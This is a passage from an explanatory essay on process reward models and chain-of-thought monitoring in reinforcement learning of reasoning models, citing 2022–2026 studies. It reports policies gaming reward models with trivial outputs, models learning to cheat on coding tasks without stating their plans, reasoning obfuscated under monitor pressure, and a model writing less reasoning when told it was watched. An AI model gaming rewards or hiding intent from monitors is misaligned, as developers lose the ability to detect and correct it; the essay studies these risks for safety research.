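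*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also found a policy that eventually learned to write a single step and stop. It attributes the type of exploit mainly to the pattern of labels in the PRM's training data. When the researchers kept the usual supervised training but used the labelling pattern from their unsupervised PRM, the trivial exploits disappeared.

### Scores that rise without better answers

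Using the lowest step score as the reward does not by itself prevent a model from exploiting a PRM. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on AIME 2024 problems with only PRM scores as the reward. One run used the lowest step score from the Qwen team's PRM. Within 100 training steps, the reward had reached its maximum and accuracy had dropped to zero, because every response had become "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so its lowest step score was very high.

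The other run used Skywork-1.5B, a PRM that estimates the chance of success, and took the score of the last step as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 per cent. To find out what the policy had learned, the researchers reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, and rewording the trained policy's solutions lowered it to 0.472, removing 43 per cent of the gain. The other 57 per cent remained, but with accuracy so low it is hardly evidence of better mathematics.

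Ordinary tests had barely revealed this sensitivity to style. When the team reworded existing solutions, the average score from the larger 7-billion-parameter Skywork model changed by only −0.02 and that from the Qwen PRM by −0.01. Resistance to one kind of attack also did not reliably predict resistance to another. A search for 100 tokens that would inflate the scores of flawed solutions raised Skywork-1.5B's average on new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. The search failed against the Qwen PRM, yet that model was exploited fastest in reinforcement learning.

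Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that current PRMs detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning is too strong for the Qwen PRM. Its score fell by 0.85 on average when they changed the numbers in a question so that the solution no longer fitted. Their training test is also unusually harsh. A 1.5-billion-parameter model can solve very few AIME problems, so it had almost no way to earn a high score without exploiting the PRM. Cheng and colleagues used larger models and easier problems, and their policies improved for a couple of hundred steps before exploits became dominant. A PRM may therefore be useful for a limited time, or alongside some answer checks, even if it fails as the only reward throughout training.

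General models that apply written rubrics would probably not accept "Happy Birthday" as a solution, but they can be lenient, and a policy can learn to exploit that. In Gandhi and colleagues' DRACO experiments, the policy was lenient when it judged its own rollouts. With a stricter voting rule for training, the self-judged policy still improved on the hidden tests. This result comes from one agent task and one fairly short run, so longer training could turn out differently.

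### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Checking only final answers has the opposite weakness. Empty responses are unlikely to pass, but faulty reasoning passes if it happens to reach the right answer, and uniform credit then reinforces the faulty steps. The table shows how many solutions with right answers in *ProcessBench* contained at least one wrong step, according to the human markers.

| Problems | Solutions with right answers | With a wrong step | Share |
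|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

No model was much worse than the others. The solutions date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may have different rates, but the rates in these solutions rise steeply with difficulty.

Averaging over many rollouts discourages errors that lower the chance of success, such as the slip in 17 × 24, but not errors that raise it. Suppose the policy solves a problem 10 per cent of the time, and an unjustified guess is right 30 per cent of the time. The guess gets an average weight of 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2, so training makes it more common. Once the policy's overall success rate has risen to 50 per cent, the weight is −0.2 and training discourages the guess. If an unjustified step always leads to the right answer, training on outcomes will never discourage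 it.

Estimating credit from continuations, or with a perfectly accurate critic, doesn't change this. Both methods estimate how much a step raises the chance of a right answer, and the guess does raise it. More precise credit for outcomes reduces noise, but only a judgement of whether the step is correct, or a harder check, can penalise an invalid step that leads to the right answer.

It is harder to establish whether training raises the share of flawed solutions among right answers. The figures from *ProcessBench* cover several models but don't compare them before and after training. Early work by Uesato and colleagues on grade-school problems suggests that training on outcomes reduces wrong answers more readily than faulty reasoning, which could leave the share high without raising it.

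A related fault became more common in one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, which combined answer checks with PRM scores at twice their usual weight. Until step 360, no response that the checker marked correct was highly repetitive. Then long, repetitive responses with accepted answers began to appear, and training collapsed by step 365. Giving such responses a reward of 0 helped little, because the policy learned forms of repetition that the detector missed. However, the repetition is not a logical error, and the doubled weight on PRM scores may have contributed to it.

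A simple comparison of checkpoints could also mislead. Suppose that before training a policy correctly answers 90 easy problems, with flawed reasoning in 4 per cent of them, and 10 hard problems, with flawed reasoning in 50 per cent. The overall rate of flawed reasoning among its right answers is 8.6 per cent. After training it correctly answers the same 90 easy problems, with 2 per cent flawed, and 60 hard ones, with 40 per cent flawed. Its reasoning has improved on both easy and hard problems, but the overall rate has doubled to 17.2 per cent because it now solves more hard problems. A fair test would have people mark the reasoning behind right answers to the same problems at several points in one training run.

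Step judges could reduce the problem, but their accuracy is limited. On Omni-MATH, the PRM that the Qwen team trained on human labels located 29.8 per cent of the errors and approved about 86 per cent of the sound solutions. If it did equally well on solutions with right answers, then among 100 of them it would locate the error in about 15 of the 52 flawed ones and wrongly object to about 7 of the 48 sound ones, or roughly one wrong objection for every two errors located.

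## How credit within a response affects oversight of reasoning

A judge that scores a model's reasoning during training reads the same text that people use to find out what the model is doing. Researchers call the reasoning before an answer the *chain of thought* (CoT). A *monitor* is an automated system that reads the CoT and flags signs of misbehaviour, so that the developer can block the response or investigate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses *monitorability* to mean how reliably monitors can spot errors or unsafe conduct in what a model writes and does. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves the plan out.

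Researchers disagree about whether rewarding individual steps makes the reasoning more or less useful for this purpose.

### Supervising the process

The safety argument for judging steps is older than today's reasoning models. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), the research organisation Ought placed machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, people divide a task into steps they understand and supervise those steps directly. At the other, training adjusts the whole system to improve its final results. For example, an outcome-based business adviser would learn from business returns which product launches and hires look good in hindsight, while a process-based adviser would imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor who has evaluated them thoroughly with AI tools.

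Ought gave two reasons for supervising a system's process rather than its outcomes. It lets developers apply machine learning where they have no outcomes to train on, as in long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research. In the long term, it helps avoid catastrophes from systems that game an outcome measure. If a supervisor has to approve each step beforehand, a system isn't rewarded for reaching a good score by a method nobody has examined.

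Uesato et al. and Lightman et al. similarly argued that, in language models, feedback on steps rewards reasoning that people endorse. But Lightman et al. used their process reward model to choose among finished solutions, not to train the policy that wrote them. Their results therefore don't show what happens to the reasoning once a policy has learned to score well with the reward model.

The argument also doesn't cover every method that uses a "process reward". Ought describes an intermediate kind of adviser that imitates human decisions but uses an opaque predictor of long-term results to choose between options that look equally good. A PRM trained on continuation labels, such as Math-Shepherd's, resembles that predictor because it can score a step highly without anyone having approved of it. PRM800K's human labels are much closer to what Ought meant.

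A further assumption is that the written steps produce the answer. This holds if software runs each step separately and passes only the written result to the next. A language model does much of its computation inside the network, so it can write acceptable steps that have little influence on its answer.

### When the judge reads the reasoning

The argument against scoring written reasoning is that the score rewards whatever the judge likes to read. OpenAI researchers studied this in 2025 with a monitor that looked for reward hacking in programming tasks. The monitor was much better at catching cheating when it could read the model's reasoning. But when the researchers made such a monitor's verdicts part of the reward, the model could learn to keep cheating without stating its intention.

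Suppose, for example, that a policy attempts a programming task honestly in 60 per cent of its rollouts and passes the tests in 30 per cent of those attempts. In the other 40 per cent of rollouts it cheats, usually after writing down its plan, and always passes. The monitor subtracts 1 from the reward when it detects such a plan.

| Rollout | Share | Average reward, no monitor | Advantage | Average reward, monitor | Advantage |
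|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 60% | 0.3 | −0.28 | 0.3 | +0.07 |
| Cheats and states the plan | 35% | 1 | +0.42 | 0 | −0.23 |
| Cheats without stating it | 5% | 1 | +0.42 | 1 | +0.77 |

At first the penalty helps, because it discourages stated cheating and encourages honest attempts. But silent cheating has by far the largest advantage. Once stated cheating has disappeared, honest attempts earn below-average reward and become less common too. The policy then cheats more and more, but the monitor doesn't detect it.

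If the model can't cheat without writing out a plan, the last row of the table is empty and the penalty works. The danger therefore depends on what the model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied both abilities. Models reasoned better without a chain of thought when their base model predicted text better, and some architecture changes also helped. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could make the chain of thought more controllable. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but takes them as a sign that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

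Models' control over their chain of thought has improved quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to reshape their reasoning on request. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports later figures from the system card of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions to modify its reasoning in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When researchers told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less of it. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained no reasoning tokens.

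Astra also produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks inside OpenAI. The drop may reflect better behaviour, but it is hard to interpret if the flags depended on reading the model's reasoning, because Astra's reasoning reveals less.

### Grading by accident

OpenAI and Anthropic have both exposed reasoning to graders by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists several incidents at Anthropic. The most recent exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error affected far fewer episodes of Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training, and a miscommunication exposed reasoning in the training of Opus 4.

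OpenAI built a system to detect training in which graders saw the model's reasoning, and found cases in its own past runs. It concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial effects, because letting the graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards they gave, and because a monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, and estimates that this evidence removes 80 per cent of the extra concern that the incident would otherwise justify. The rest comes from small effects that the tests could miss. Two graders with slightly different prompts, neither of which can see the reasoning, might disagree 3 per cent of the time. A comparison this noisy can't rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1 per cent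 of the verdicts.

The review considers one such case, in which the policy mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1 per cent of the affected rollouts and the grader marks down only those. OpenAI used the affected grader in 1.5 per cent of the rollouts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the penalty would apply to 0.0015 per cent of all rollouts. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) If the run used ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, that would still be 150 million tokens. The policy might learn to stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning, and so its monitorability score, stayed the same.

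Redwood estimates a chance of about 3 per cent that the training suppressed evidence of this kind. Even if it did, the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage. Developers would mainly lose evidence about the model's goals, which they would want before training its successor on its outputs.

OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning, and in all but one, the grading affected more samples than it had in any released model. Redwood finds this compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. Rare admissions of bad intent may change at a different speed during training.

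In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for reinforcement learning runs. One guideline, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. A developer that follows this rule can't use a PRM to score the chain of thought. The guidelines also recommend tuning graders to penalise models that exploit their training environments. A developer that follows both recommendations has to base these penalties on the model's actions and outputs.

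### Answer rewards also train the reasoning

Training still puts some pressure on reasoning that is hidden from the grader. Uniform credit gives every token of a rollout the same weight, so a reward based only on the answer still updates every reasoning token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that, because nobody supervises the reasoning directly, it may contain information that developers train outputs not to display, such as an intention to misbehave. Training still optimises the reasoning indirectly, through its contribution to a rewarded answer.

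*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) tested whether this indirect pressure can make reasoning less informative. The researchers rewarded models for doing a task and penalised them when a monitor that saw the output but not the reasoning objected. The reasoning could still become harder to monitor. They identify two ways this *spillover* can happen. A model that learns to make its outputs look safe may start making its reasoning look safe too. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking output more likely, because later tokens depend on earlier ones, and training then reinforces both.

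As an example of the second route, suppose a policy describes a forbidden method openly in its reasoning in half of its rollouts and uses vague wording in the other half. It completes the task 80 per cent of the time either way. A monitor that sees only the answer gives a penalty of 1 to half of the rollouts with open reasoning but to only a tenth of those with vague reasoning, because the open wording tends to reappear in the answer.

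| Reasoning | Task reward | Average penalty | Total | Advantage, total reward | Advantage, task reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Vague | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | +0.2 | 0 |

Ordinary training makes the open reasoning less likely, although no grader has read it. The last column shows the paper's remedy for this route, which applies the output penalty only to the output tokens and the task reward to the whole rollout. For the first route, the paper uses separate models for the reasoning and the output. These remedies gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

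Directing the penalty in this way deliberately biases the gradient. In the example, vague reasoning lowers the expected penalty, and an unbiased policy gradient would reinforce it. The trainer gives up this part of the improvement, which means the model has to learn to keep the forbidden content out of its output whatever its reasoning contains. The method also requires a penalty separate from the task reward, so it can't be used when the only reward is whether a program passes its tests.

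More accurate outcome credit wouldn't remove the spillover either, and could speed it up. Under uniform credit with a fixed baseline of 0.5, the weight on the open reasoning averages −0.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 if success and penalties are independent. A trainer would need about 41 rollouts with open reasoning to estimate that average with a standard error of 0.1. Exact credit would be −0.2 every time, so the average pressure would be the same, but a policy could need fewer rollouts to learn to drop the revealing sentence. This conclusion rests on arithmetic alone, and an experiment would have to show whether the difference matters in practice.

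The evidence from large models is mixed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that models which think for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning did not seem to meaningfully reduce monitorability at the training scales OpenAI had reached. That work came before Astra. Redwood Research thinks that spillover, or training new models on the outputs of earlier ones, may well have affected monitorability more than the small amount of accidental grading did, so it warns against focusing too much on keeping graders away from the reasoning.

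### Objections to each source of credit

Methods that assign credit within a response differ in whether anything scores the reasoning by reading it.

| Source of credit | What reads the reasoning | Main concern for oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer, uniform credit | Nothing | Spillover from the answer reward |
| Continuations, as in VinePPO | Only the policy, to continue it | Spillover, with less noise |
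| Critic, as in PPO | A model trained to predict the reward | Spillover, and errors in the critic that favour certain wording |
| PRM or rubric applied to the reasoning | A judge | The policy learns what the judge likes |
| Continuations at a point chosen by a judge, as in PROVER | A judge, which doesn't set the size of the bonus | Spillover, concentrated where the judge looks |
| Replay with a hint, as in ORSD | The policy with extra information | A pull towards what the policy would write with the hint |

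When credit is estimated from continuations, a reassuring sentence that leaves the chance of success unchanged gets zero credit on average, even if a judge would have liked it. For the same reason, candour earns no credit in itself. A sentence that announces a plan to cheat gets the same credit as a vaguer one that leads to the same cheating, if the response is equally likely to pass the tests after either one.

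Ought's argument therefore gives little support to using continuations, even though they provide a score for every step. A PRM trained on human judgements of correctness fits the argument better, but it creates the incentive to please a reader. This trade-off matters most for private reasoning. A developer can judge an agent's actions without grading its chain of thought, as Dr.Credit does with the web pages an agent opens, but the reward for those actions could still affect the chain of thought.

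The objection to judges is weaker if the reward for reasoning doesn't depend on a judge's taste. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. It needs no labels and no monitor. The measure behind it is mutual information. For a prompt x, reasoning z and answer a, it is

average of log [π(a | x, z) / π(a | x)]

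where π(a | x) is the answer's probability averaged over all the reasoning the policy might write. If a piece of reasoning raises the probability of the answer that follows from 0.5 to 0.9, it contributes log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. Filler that leaves the probability at 0.5 contributes nothing.

The tests covered three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable: one through compression of the reasoning, one through training against a monitor, and one through fine-tuning on synthetic documents. The training improved monitorability in all three. In models without this problem, it made monitors better at predicting unsafe responses. Direct pressure on reasoning can therefore make it more informative, at least in these tests.

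Mutual information does not require the reasoning to be readable. A private code would score as well as plain English if the policy could use it to determine the answer. Reasoning can also predict an answer without revealing why the model gave it. The monitors' improved predictions are therefore better evidence than a rise in the training objective. A harder test would be to continue ordinary reinforcement learning afterwards, with penalties on the output, and measure how long the improvement lasts.
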